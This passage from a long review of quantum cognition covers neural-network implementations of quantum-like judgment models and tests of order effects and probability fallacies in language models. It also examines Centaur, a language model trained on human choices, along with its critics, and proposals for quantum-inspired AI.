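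Tull and Ozawa use essentially this switch to show that a classical model can have order effects. Khrennikov and colleagues acknowledge that their state space is classical and that the quantum-like effects come from the way answers change the state. The example would model the Clinton–Gore poll poorly, because the example's two answers always differ when A comes first and never differ when B does, which is the largest possible violation of the QQ equality. The framework allows other matrices, but the modeller has to choose them. Neural activity supplies the mental state, but nothing known about neurons explains why answering B should reassign the signals.

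Khrennikov and colleagues also describe "entanglement" between two networks whose signals are correlated. The joint state is a table of probabilities for pairs of signals, one from each network. The correlations are between classical events, so questions that each act on only one network cannot produce a CHSH value above 2.

### The missing evidence from recordings

These constructions show how ordinary neurons could carry out quantum-like calculations, but recordings have not shown that neurons do so when people make judgments. De Barros compared his simulation with people's choices, not with their brain activity. Khrennikov and colleagues describe their model as "far from experimental implementation", partly because it is hard to map the brain's networks in the detail the model requires.

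Khrennikov and colleagues cite studies that used a related quantum-like method to diagnose depression and schizophrenia from real electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity through the scalp. That method arranges the data in tree-like structures rather than in the table of signals described above. *Quantum-like Behavior without Quantum Physics II* (2018) presents another theory of neural dynamics, which makes predictions about schizophrenia, dementia and epilepsy, and its abstract reports some supporting evidence. Success in identifying an illness would not show that the brain uses projections to answer a question about Clinton.

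To test the two-unit circuit, researchers would need to record brain activity while people answer incompatible questions. They could check whether the activity for one question is a fixed rotation of the activity for the other, and whether answering resets the activity as the model requires. They would also have to compare the results with classical models in which answering changes brain activity in some other way.

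### How the cost grows

An ordinary computer can simulate a small quantum model with very little computation. A state with d dimensions needs d complex numbers, and rotating it takes at most d² weights. The prisoner's dilemma model has four dimensions, so it needs four complex numbers and at most 16 weights for each rotation.

The memory needed rises steeply if a model represents many yes/no features as separate quantum bits, because n quantum bits need 2ⁿ complex numbers. The memory figures below assume the common standard of 16 bytes per complex number.

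| State | Complex numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, in two dimensions | 2 | 32 bytes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 64 bytes |
| 10 quantum bits | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 quantum bits | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 quantum bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each complex number took four neurons, two each for the real and imaginary parts, the whole brain could store the state of at most 34 quantum bits. A model of judgment that needed 50 quantum bits in an arbitrary state would therefore be hard to reconcile with this kind of neural circuit. The models of polls, the Linda problem and the prisoner's dilemma are far smaller.

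Large models do not always need the full list of numbers either. If the features are independent, each quantum bit can have its own state, and n quantum bits need only 2n complex numbers. Incompatible questions can also share the same few dimensions, so the two-unit circuit could handle any number of them, with a different set of weights for each.

Classical probability has a similar problem. A joint distribution over n yes/no features has 2ⁿ − 1 independent probabilities, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Bayesian modellers reduce this number by assuming that most features depend directly on only a few others. Exponential growth alone is therefore not a reason to think human judgment needs quantum hardware.

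### What universal approximation guarantees

The two-unit circuit has hand-chosen weights and a built-in squaring step. Standard neural networks usually have neither, but they can still approximate the calculation. In 1989, George Cybenko proved a universal approximation theorem for networks with one hidden layer between input and output. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result that year.

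Such a network calculates

N(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where x is the list of inputs, m is the number of hidden units, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the other numbers. Take any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs (including its endpoints), and any margin of error above zero. For suitable choices of σ, the theorem guarantees that some finite network stays within that margin over the whole range.

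A neural network can approximate squaring with a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Ten of these units can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight segments, with an error of at most 0.0025. For the coordinate 0.979, they give a probability of about 0.960 instead of 0.958. More units would reduce the error.

The same reasoning covers the rest of the calculation, with one exception. Resetting the state means dividing by the length of its projection, which is impossible when that length is zero. The theorem therefore applies only if the network excludes answers less likely than some tiny threshold. This hardly matters in practice, because people would almost never give those answers. The network also needs feedback or some other memory to carry the new state to the next question.

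The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Training usually starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce errors on a set of examples. It may stop at a poor solution, or produce a network that fits the examples well but fails on new questions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size will be accurate enough.

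The universal approximation theorem is also no evidence for quantum probability, since it applies equally to the continuous functions in a Bayesian model or in a model that violates the QQ equality. Matching people's answers would not show that a network works as people do, either, because it might only be reproducing memorised answers, as the three-state table does for the Clinton–Gore poll.

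## Survey questions put to language models

In July 2026, Kang tested whether a language model's answers satisfy the QQ equality, as answers in dozens of human surveys do. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Alibaba developed and tuned to follow instructions.

### Eighteen pairs of questions

Ten of Kang's 18 question pairs came from earlier surveys, including the Clinton–Gore poll. Three more repeated old questions with new names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore. The other five were new, and one asked whether each of two job applicants should get an interview.

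For each pair, Kang took these steps:

1. Put question A to the model and read the probability of each permitted answer as the next token.
2. Write one of the answers into the conversation, as if the model had given it, then ask question B and read the probabilities again. Do the same with the other answer to A.
3. Multiply the probabilities to get the chance of each combination of answers.
4. Repeat the procedure with question B first.

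This gives the full table of probabilities for both orders without thousands of simulated interviews. In the 13 pairs with old survey wording, the model answered with a letter, such as A for yes and B for no. Kang ran these pairs again with the letters swapped and averaged the results. The equality counted as holding if the two disagreement rates differed by at most 2 percentage points.

It held for five of the 18 pairs and failed for 13. Two of the failures were gaps of about 2 and 5 points, which could easily go undetected in a poll the size of the Clinton–Gore one. The other 11 were gaps of at least 18 points, larger than the 15-point gap in the baseball poll that Wang and Busemeyer had to explain away.

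The table shows the gap for five of the pairs. The last two columns are averages over both sets of letters, and the final column comes from a second run with a different prompt.

| Questions | First letters | Swapped letters | Average | Survey-respondent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | −0.56 | 0.92 | 0.18 | −0.57 |
| Blair and Brown | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −1.00 |
| Racial hostility | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
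| A pair from a 1979 survey | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −1.00 |
| Affirmative action | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

### Why the result counts neither way

For 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the probabilities that Kang read were above 99% for one answer or the other. If both answers are certain, they disagree either always or never, so the disagreement rate in each order is 1 or 0. The gap between the orders can only be −1, 0 or 1, though averaging over the two sets of letters also makes −0.5 and 0.5 possible. The equality was an informative test in the Clinton–Gore poll because the two rates could have taken any value from 0 to 1. With near-certain answers, the result depends on whether one or two answers flip when the order changes.

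The five passes are therefore weak evidence. Three of those pairs had almost no order effect, so the equality held trivially, as it does in a Bayesian model. Another pair passed despite large order effects. When question A came first, the model had a 39% chance of saying yes to both questions and a 61% chance of saying no to both. When B came first, it always said no to both. The chance of a yes to each question therefore moved by 39 points, but the disagreement rate was zero in both orders because the second answer always repeated the first. A classical process that repeats the first answer is enough to produce this result.

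The failures are no easier to interpret, because many depend on the letters. Swapping A and B changed whether the equality held for four of the 13 lettered pairs. For the Clinton–Gore questions, the equality failed with both sets of letters but in opposite directions. Averaged over both sets, the chance of a yes for Clinton fell by 28 points when his question came second, and the chance of a yes for Gore rose by 46 when his did. People surveyed in 1997 showed the reverse pattern, with Clinton gaining and Gore losing, but a result that changes so much with the choice of letter does not reflect a stable opinion of either man.

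Even a stable failure would not show that the model differs from people, because the human evidence concerns groups. If every member of a group satisfies the equality, so does the group, but a group can satisfy it even when no member does. Suppose that half of a group always give two different answers when Clinton comes first and never do when Gore comes first, while the other half do the opposite. Every member violates the equality as badly as possible, yet the group's disagreement rate is one half in both orders. Researchers cannot easily find out whether individual people satisfy the equality, since an interviewer cannot erase someone's memory and ask the questions again in the other order.

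### Asking for an average American

Kang then told the model to answer as "an average adult American survey respondent" would have in the year of the original survey, which was possible for eight pairs. The answers stayed near-certain for seven of them, and the share of probabilities above 99% rose only from 78% to 79%.

The prompt changed the model's answers. Failures among the eight pairs rose from four to six. The 1979 pair went from a pass to the largest possible failure, because the model's answers now always differed in one question order and never in the other.

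The wording of the prompt may be part of the problem, because it calls for an average respondent's answer rather than the variety of answers a thousand respondents would give. If slightly more than half of Americans trusted Clinton, a model that answers yes every time is following the instruction reasonably well.

### Combinations of events

Other researchers have tested language models for the errors that people make about "and" and "or". The largest direct comparison is *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Pothos and two colleagues. It uses data from the study that introduced the quantum sequential sampler. Shortly before the 2020 election, 553 Americans in that study judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning various states.

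For each person, the researchers gave GPT-5 a persona with the same age, gender, education and home state, and asked it the same 78 questions. The model could see only its seven most recent questions and answers, a rough imitation of human working memory. This produced 43,134 judgments.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these fallacies that exceed both events | 37.0% | 0.5% |
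| "Or" judgments with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of these fallacies that fall below both events | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error when the chances of two opposite outcomes should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error when the chances of four combinations should add up to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |

GPT-5 was much more coherent than people. The researchers argued that its remaining errors resemble those allowed by the 2011 quantum model, in which a conjunction can be more probable than one of its parts but not both. The correlation between the number of conjunction fallacies and the number of disjunction fallacies was 0.97 across personas and 0.03 across people.

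Both findings can be explained classically. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. If Trump wins Ohio, he almost certainly wins Missouri too, so the chance of winning both should be only slightly below 68%. A small variation in the answers can push the estimate for both above 68% but not above 91%, which produces the same kind of fallacy that GPT-5 made.

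The correlation could follow from consistent arithmetic. Suppose the model treats the chance of "A or B" as 1 minus the chance of neither. If it rates "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" below "Trump wins Ohio", it must also rate "Biden wins both" above "Biden wins Ohio". Every disjunction fallacy would then come with a conjunction fallacy about the opposite outcomes, so the two errors would be about equally common. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation could instead be a side effect of how rarely GPT-5 made either error.

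Older models made more human-like mistakes. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events about weather and politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' sums were too high in the same pattern as people's, though the errors were smaller in the larger models. Zhu and Griffiths explained the pattern with the Bayesian sampler, which adjusts for small samples by adding the same amount to every estimate. The sum above adds two estimates and subtracts one, so it is too high by that amount. Sums with two more additions than subtractions are too high by twice as much. A respondent who answered 0.5 to every question would also show this pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for the mechanism.

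### The newest models

Two studies from late 2026 use newly written problems. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote 20 character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who hikes on weekends and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. When Jhang asked how likely it was that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%.

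Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the combination a lower average probability than its unlikely part, as probability theory requires. These averages show no general tendency towards the human error of rating the combination higher, though they could hide individual answers that make it.

Jhang also compared asking for each probability in a separate conversation with asking for all of them at once. Asking separately raised the probability given to the combination, relative to that of its unlikely part, by 2.5 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 3.4 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The surrounding questions still influence these models' judgments, though only slightly, plausibly because a model can check the two statements against each other when both are in the same conversation.

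Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability, which people broke in the prisoner's dilemma and the face experiment. In one type of problem, the model reads a news source's track record and its report about some claim. Separate conversations then ask for the following:

- the chance that the claim is true
- the chances that the source is careful and that it is careless
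- the chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and if it is careless

The first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the chances that the source is careful or careless. In quantum terms, any difference would be interference.

Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest average gap, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near one half. The average shortfall in the human prisoner's dilemma experiments was about 17 points, although that task asked people to choose rather than estimate.

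Some of the gap is sensitivity to wording, so Potash asked a subset of the questions in three ways. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had sizeable gaps that persisted across all three wordings. The direct answers tended to be too high in Haiku and DeepSeek and too low in Gemini, and most of the inconsistency varied from problem to problem. These results show no sign of an interference effect that the models share with people.

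### Models that agree with themselves

Answers vary much more from person to person than from one attempt to the next by the same model. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely traffic is to be worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100. Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

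The models' ratings agreed with people's for inferences that were very likely or very unlikely. They differed in the middle of the scale, where people disagreed most and the models seldom placed a rating. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 inferences. When Kamath and colleagues asked a new group of people about 30 of these inferences, the spread of ratings was similar to the first group's, so the human variation is reproducible.

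The researchers tried several ways to make the models' answers more varied. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, made the models produce endless random text before their answers reached human-like variety. Giving the model a different persona for each rating had limited effects. The combined answers of all eight models came closer to the human spread but did not match it. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number all 30 times.

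People and models can also get similar overall scores while differing in their abilities. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models searched for the one button out of four that was more likely to show red. People and the best models succeeded about 61% of the time. But several models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from the evidence, while every model was worse than people at choosing which button to test next.

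Question format also affects the answers of many models. Kang describes a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that put questions from the World Values Survey to 18 language models in 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all the models had a recency bias, a preference for answers late in the list. Other studies that Kang reviews found that models favour particular option letters, and that the effect of question order on personality tests varies by model. Researchers who do not control for a preference for the last option or the letter A can mistake it for an order effect between two questions.

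### Familiar problems, single respondents and tuning

Language models learn from text that includes the classic experiments and explanations of them. A model may give the usual human answer to the Linda problem because that answer appears in its training text, or avoid the error because textbooks explain it. According to Jhang's review, GPT-3 committed the Linda fallacy in 2023, and a 2024 study found that models made fewer errors on a modified version when the researchers disguised words that trigger the stereotype. Neither result shows how a model judges an unfamiliar person.

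Kang's renamed questions tested for this, but three pairs are too few to settle the matter. In one pair, renaming cut the gap between the disagreement rates from 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, to zero. The GPT-5 study faced a similar problem because the model could already have learned who won in 2020, so the researchers repeated the task with 100 personas and an imaginary forecast of the 2028 election. The fallacy rates fell further, to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", so prior knowledge of the result does not explain GPT-5's coherence.

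A second difficulty is that a survey samples many people, while most of these studies sample one model many times. If a model answers yes with probability 0.6, that describes uncertainty about its next answer, not a population split 60 to 40. Personas are meant to supply such a population. In the GPT-5 study, however, age, gender and education had no clear effect on the fallacy rates, so the 553 personas were closer to one respondent taking the test 553 times than to 553 different people.

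Tuning a language model into an assistant may remove variation from its output. Kang cites research in which training on people's preferences made models' output less diverse, while models without that training gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-4B's near-certainty could come from this tuning, from the single-letter format or from strong preferences about the questions. Kang tested only the tuned version, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

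### A better experiment

An experiment that dealt with these problems would first test people. Researchers would write perhaps 40 new pairs of questions about invented politicians, companies and disputes, and keep them unpublished until the study ended. For each pair, 2,000 people would answer the questions in each order. If about a quarter of them gave different answers to the two questions, researchers could usually detect a difference of 3 percentage points in that rate between the two orders.

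Some pairs should include a background sentence before each question, like the sentences about gambling in the baseball poll. If people's answers to these pairs violate the equality, a human-like model's answers should violate it on the same pairs. This is a harder test than checking whether the model satisfies the equality on every pair, since a model with no order effects would do that automatically.

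The simulated population would need real differences between its members. Researchers could build each respondent from a long interview with an actual person, and use several model families, each both before and after tuning. They would set the mix in advance and use it for both question orders. Comparing the two versions of each model would show how much variation tuning removes.

Before looking at order effects, researchers would check that the simulated respondents disagree about as much as people do on single questions. They would exclude any model that failed this check. They would then test the remaining models in several question formats, shuffling the options and letters and collecting answers both by letter and in free text.

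Researchers can also ask the same simulated respondent the questions in both orders, starting a fresh conversation each time, which is impossible with people. They can then calculate the gap for each respondent as well as for the group, and see whether the group satisfies the equality because its members do or because their violations cancel out.

The last step would be to fit the same rival models to both sets of answers: a projective model, the repeat-choice models, and classical state-changing models with a similar number of adjustable parameters. Each would be fitted to half of the question pairs and tested on the other half. If the same model, with similar parameters, best predicted the answers of both people and machines, that would be much stronger evidence of similarity than both sets of answers satisfying the QQ equality. The similarity would still be between patterns of answers,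 and the machines would still be classical neural networks.

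## Centaur: a language model trained on human choices

Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 learned mainly from text, and their developers then tuned them to be useful assistants, not to reproduce human errors. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model directly on people's choices. They designed the model, Centaur, to predict behaviour in any psychological experiment that a researcher can describe in words.

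### Ten million choices

Centaur is a modified version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Its training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, sorting objects into categories and similar tasks. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text. In one experiment, the text begins with an explanation that four keys earn different numbers of points, then lists every key the person pressed and the points each press earned.

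Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, a method called QLoRA. Each layer of the network multiplies its input X by a table of weights W. The method adds a second term:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Here α is a fixed scale, L₁ is a table with eight columns, and L₂ is a table with eight rows. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. Across the whole network, training added about 100 million numbers, or 0.15% of Llama's size. It counted only errors in predicting the human choices, not the surrounding text, and took about five days on one chip.

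### What the fit measures

The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood. For each choice, they took the probability the model gave to the option the person picked, calculated its natural logarithm and removed the minus sign. The score is the average of these numbers, so lower is better.

Suppose a person chooses left three times and right once. Three models would score as follows:

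| Probability the model gives to "left" each time | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 for every choice | 0.69 |
| 75% | (3 × 0.29 + 1.39) / 4 | 0.56 |
| 99% | (3 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 4 | 1.16 |

The third model favours the option the person chose three times out of four, but it scores worst because it was almost certain when it was wrong. Models therefore score better when their uncertainty matches how much people's choices vary. If this person chooses left at random three-quarters of the time, no model can be expected to score better than 0.56 in the long run. Researchers call such a limit a noise ceiling.

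Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They then tried it on experiments that were not in Psych-101:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
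| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The specialised models are psychological theories, each built for a particular kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. For new participants, the scores mean that Centaur typically gave their actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The logic problems were the hardest test, because the researchers had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data.

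By the paper's count, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but some of those models were weak. The 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, includes a gardening task in which people accept or reject a tree. The specialised model scored 0.91, worse than the 0.69 expected from tossing a coin (lower is better). In the task with a third option, it scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, add that the procedure puts traditional models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately and here they were fitted with one set of parameters for everyone.

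### The missing test

None of these results shows whether Centaur reproduces the effects central to quantum cognition. The preprint lists 40 types of experiment in Psych-101, and none is named after question order, the conjunction fallacy or the disjunction effect. The nearest is "probabilistic reasoning", which may include judgments about combinations of events. For this type, Binz and colleagues report an average score of 2.37 for Centaur and 2.64 for Llama, but no score for a specialised model and no count of fallacies. The tests on new experiments included economic games, but testing for the disjunction effect would require comparing players who know their opponent's move with players who don't.

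Average scores cannot fill this gap, because order effects barely change them. Clinton's rating in the Gallup poll, for example, was 50% in one order and 57% in the other. A model that ignored the order and predicted 53.5% for both would score only about 0.0025 worse than a model with the exact percentages. Centaur's average lead over Llama is more than 50 times as large, so a model could fit human choices very well and still show no order effects.

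The missing test is to give Centaur new pairs of questions in both orders, read its probabilities for each answer, and compare its order effects and disagreement rates with people's. Researchers could test conjunctions and choices with known and unknown outcomes in the same way. Centaur's training penalises false certainty, so it should suit this test better than Qwen3-4B, whose near-certain answers made the QQ equality uninformative.

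The result would mean more if the training data contained no experiments on these effects, because Centaur would then have had to learn them from ordinary text or from other kinds of choices. If it showed the effects only after training on such experiments, researchers would learn that a classical network can be taught the pattern, which they would already expect from universal approximation.

### Taking away the task

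Critics have asked whether Centaur uses the task at all. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last one, and a model could exploit these without reading anything else. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models even with no task in the prompt. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the history of choices was removed. Similarly, the preprint reports that in two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed rewards, Centaur matched but did not beat the specialised models when it had to predict each choice without seeing the person's earlier ones.

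Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best:

- **Without instructions**, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- **With a false instruction** always to output the letter J, it again beat them on all four.
- **With only the list of past choices**, it beat them on two.

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But the false instruction is a doubtful test, because the rest of the prompt still showed a real participant pressing other keys. Anyone predicting the participant's next choice should conclude that they were ignoring the instruction. The gardening task was also one of the four, so the specialised model was easy to beat there. In every case, Centaur did best with the original prompt, so it was using some of the information that Liu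 and Ding removed.

A larger study supports a middle position. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on altered prompts from 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived, so that 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than guessing:

| Prompt | Advantage that survived |
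|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words in place of what people saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
| Only the past choices, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

The models predicted almost as well without the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but past choices alone were not enough. A model that only lacked information could still score 0 by guessing, so where the values are negative, part of the loss probably comes from confident errors on prompts unlike any in the training data. Oh and Gobet tested their own models rather than Centaur itself, though they used nearly the same training data and method.

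A model can reasonably use past choices to predict later ones if people's earlier answers affect their later ones. The repetition rule for the Clinton–Gore poll depends on this effect. Using past choices is a mistake only where people rely on something else.

### Predicting a player and playing alone

In most of these tests, the model sees a person's earlier choices and predicts the next one. Namazova and colleagues explain why success at this can be misleading. For example, in a game where one of two options pays more often for 50 rounds and the other pays more often after that, a person who learns the pattern may switch only once. A rule that repeats the person's last choice will predict almost every round correctly, but if the rule plays the game by itself, nothing makes it switch when the payoffs change.

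When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play the game on its own, it switched less clearly than untuned Llama, although it had predicted the choices better. In some runs it never switched. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, but two other tasks used human data. In one, people explore more with six choices left than with one, and Centaur did not reproduce this difference. In the other, a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

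Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the same exploration task alone, and they judged its exploration to be similar to people's. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. A model can match people's average score without matching their pattern across rounds, but the two groups' conclusions about exploration remain hard to reconcile.

Centaur differs from people more clearly in memory. Science (2025) reported complaints that it recalled far too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. A blog post, *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), reports that in tests by Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and gave reaction times of 1 millisecond. Yet in the digit-recall experiment in Psych-101, Centaur predicted people's responses much better than the specialised model, scoring 0.55 against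 0.94 (lower is better). It had learned which responses people give to lists of ordinary length without acquiring the memory limit that causes their mistakes. A long list stays in the model's input text, where the network can still access it.

### New experiments and smaller models

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz and a larger group assembled Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. They found that the tuning that turns language models into assistants consistently made their behaviour less like people's. Centaur's training made its behaviour more like people's, even on tasks it had never seen. The average improvement was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, but it shows that Centaur learned something that carries over beyond its training experiments. The criticisms of how Centaur behaves when it plays alone still stand.

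Oh and Gobet found that, for new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has more than 100 times as many. Size mattered much more on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were new to the models, and only three of their 14 trained models beat the best untrained one there.

Other successors use different data. Oh and Gobet describe Socrates, a model trained on large social science surveys, which would be a natural candidate for testing the effects of question order. *HumanDec* (2026) compared two ways of training models to recognise images. Models trained on correct labels generally fit people's answers better overall, but models trained on human answers more often predicted the particular mistake a person made. This matters for quantum cognition because its best-known findings include systematic mistakes, which an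 overall score can hide.

### What a prediction explains

*Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicts choices better than existing models but argues that predicting choices doesn't explain them. An explanation of the Linda problem, for example, should identify what makes people rate the combination too high and what would stop them. The quantum account attributes the error to incompatible questions, and the noise account to misread memories. Both accounts imply further results that researchers can check. Even if Centaur's 100 million trained numbers produce the right percentages, they don't provide this kind of explanation.

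In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues support the objection with an experiment on the spaceship task. They gave other language models a description of how the rewards worked, without training them on human choices, and obtained a fit close to Centaur's. The comparison is rough, because they estimated these models' probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Centaur's come directly from the network. They also argue that Centaur lacks mechanisms which theories of human learning require, including a step for planning ahead using the chances of reaching each planet. Training could have produced such a step even though nobody programmed it, and only examining the network could rule that out.

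Brain scans do not settle the question either. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people doing the same kind of task, with the magic-carpet story or an abstract one instead of the spaceships. Neither version was in Centaur's training data. Centaur's internal activity predicted these people's brain activity better than Llama's did. The predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press buttons. Binz and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that Centaur's accuracy in predicting the choices themselves may explain this.

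Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts:

1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. It proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties.
2. They turned this description into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In these cases, people had followed the better expert against the majority.
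3. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies.

The new formula matched Centaur's fit, with a score of 71.7 against 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Unlike Centaur, it describes what people may be doing. Oh and Gobet recommend using their models the same way, to estimate how much behaviour a theory could predict. A quantum modeller could likewise use Centaur to find predictable judgments that a projective model gets wrong.

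Learning how Centaur itself arrives at its predictions requires other methods. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Unusual errors can reveal the procedure. For example, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a gap that a person who was really counting would not show. This is presumably because 30 is more common in text.

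In their study of people and models searching for the biased button, Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of how beliefs change from round to round, and found that activity inside an open language model followed the predicted changes. Researchers could examine Centaur in the same way while it answers the Clinton and Gore questions. This could show whether the first answer changes Centaur's internal state as a projection would, as a simple memory of the last answer would, or in some way that neither theory describes.

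## Proposals to build general AI on quantum principles

Centaur learned human patterns of choice from examples. Other researchers want to build quantum principles into a machine from the start, often hoping it will think more like a person. Some proposals add quantum mathematics to software for ordinary computers. Others call for quantum hardware, or redefine the ideal intelligent agent in quantum terms.

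### Quantum mathematics on ordinary computers

Khrennikov (2026), in *Natural Versus Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Quantum-Like Cognition*, distinguishes "quantum AI", which would run on quantum processors for speed, from "quantum-like AI", which would run on ordinary computers and is meant to behave more like people. He considers quantum-like AI more realistic.

In a quantum-like AI, a state vector would represent the machine's beliefs, and answering a question would change the vector through a projection or a more general quantum instrument. Khrennikov also describes a gradual version, in which the machine decides through a mathematical imitation of decoherence. A table of numbers called a density matrix then takes the place of the vector. For the earlier state vector (0.837, 0.548), the table is:

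| | Yes to B | No to B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to B | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| No to B | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The 0.70 and 0.30 are the probabilities of the two answers, and the two entries of 0.46 produce interference. Simulated contact with an environment shrinks those two entries to zero, which leaves an ordinary probability for each answer.

Khrennikov expects such machines to handle context better than present AI and to represent uncertainty more compactly than large tables of classical probabilities. The article proposes a research programme but offers no experiment or benchmark to support these expectations.

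ITMO News describes a program that treats each pair of words in a text, such as "website promotion", as a state of two quantum bits. The program calculates how entangled the state is to measure how closely the words are connected in meaning. The article presents this as a step towards human-like intelligence. Four complex numbers describe a state of two quantum bits, so an ordinary computer can do the calculation easily.

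Nebli, Saadatdoorabi and Yam (2026), in *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics*, designed a complete language model on quantum lines. They took some inspiration from quantum cognition, but their goal is to predict text and not to imitate human judgment. The model works as follows:

1. Its memory of the text so far is a list of N complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1.
2. Each new token determines a rotation of this list, which keeps its length the same.
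3. Every possible next token has its own measurement vector. The token's probability is the squared size of the projection of the memory onto that vector.

After "The bank was", the memory might hold both meanings of "bank". If the next word is "steep", the rotation should make the parts for the financial meaning cancel out and those for the riverside meaning reinforce each other.

A memory with two numbers can show the cancelling. Suppose the memory and a token's measurement vector are both (0.707, 0.707). The projection is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the token is certain. If a rotation changes the memory to (0.707, −0.707), the projection is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the token is impossible, although neither number has changed in size. Complex numbers also allow any probability between 0 and 1.

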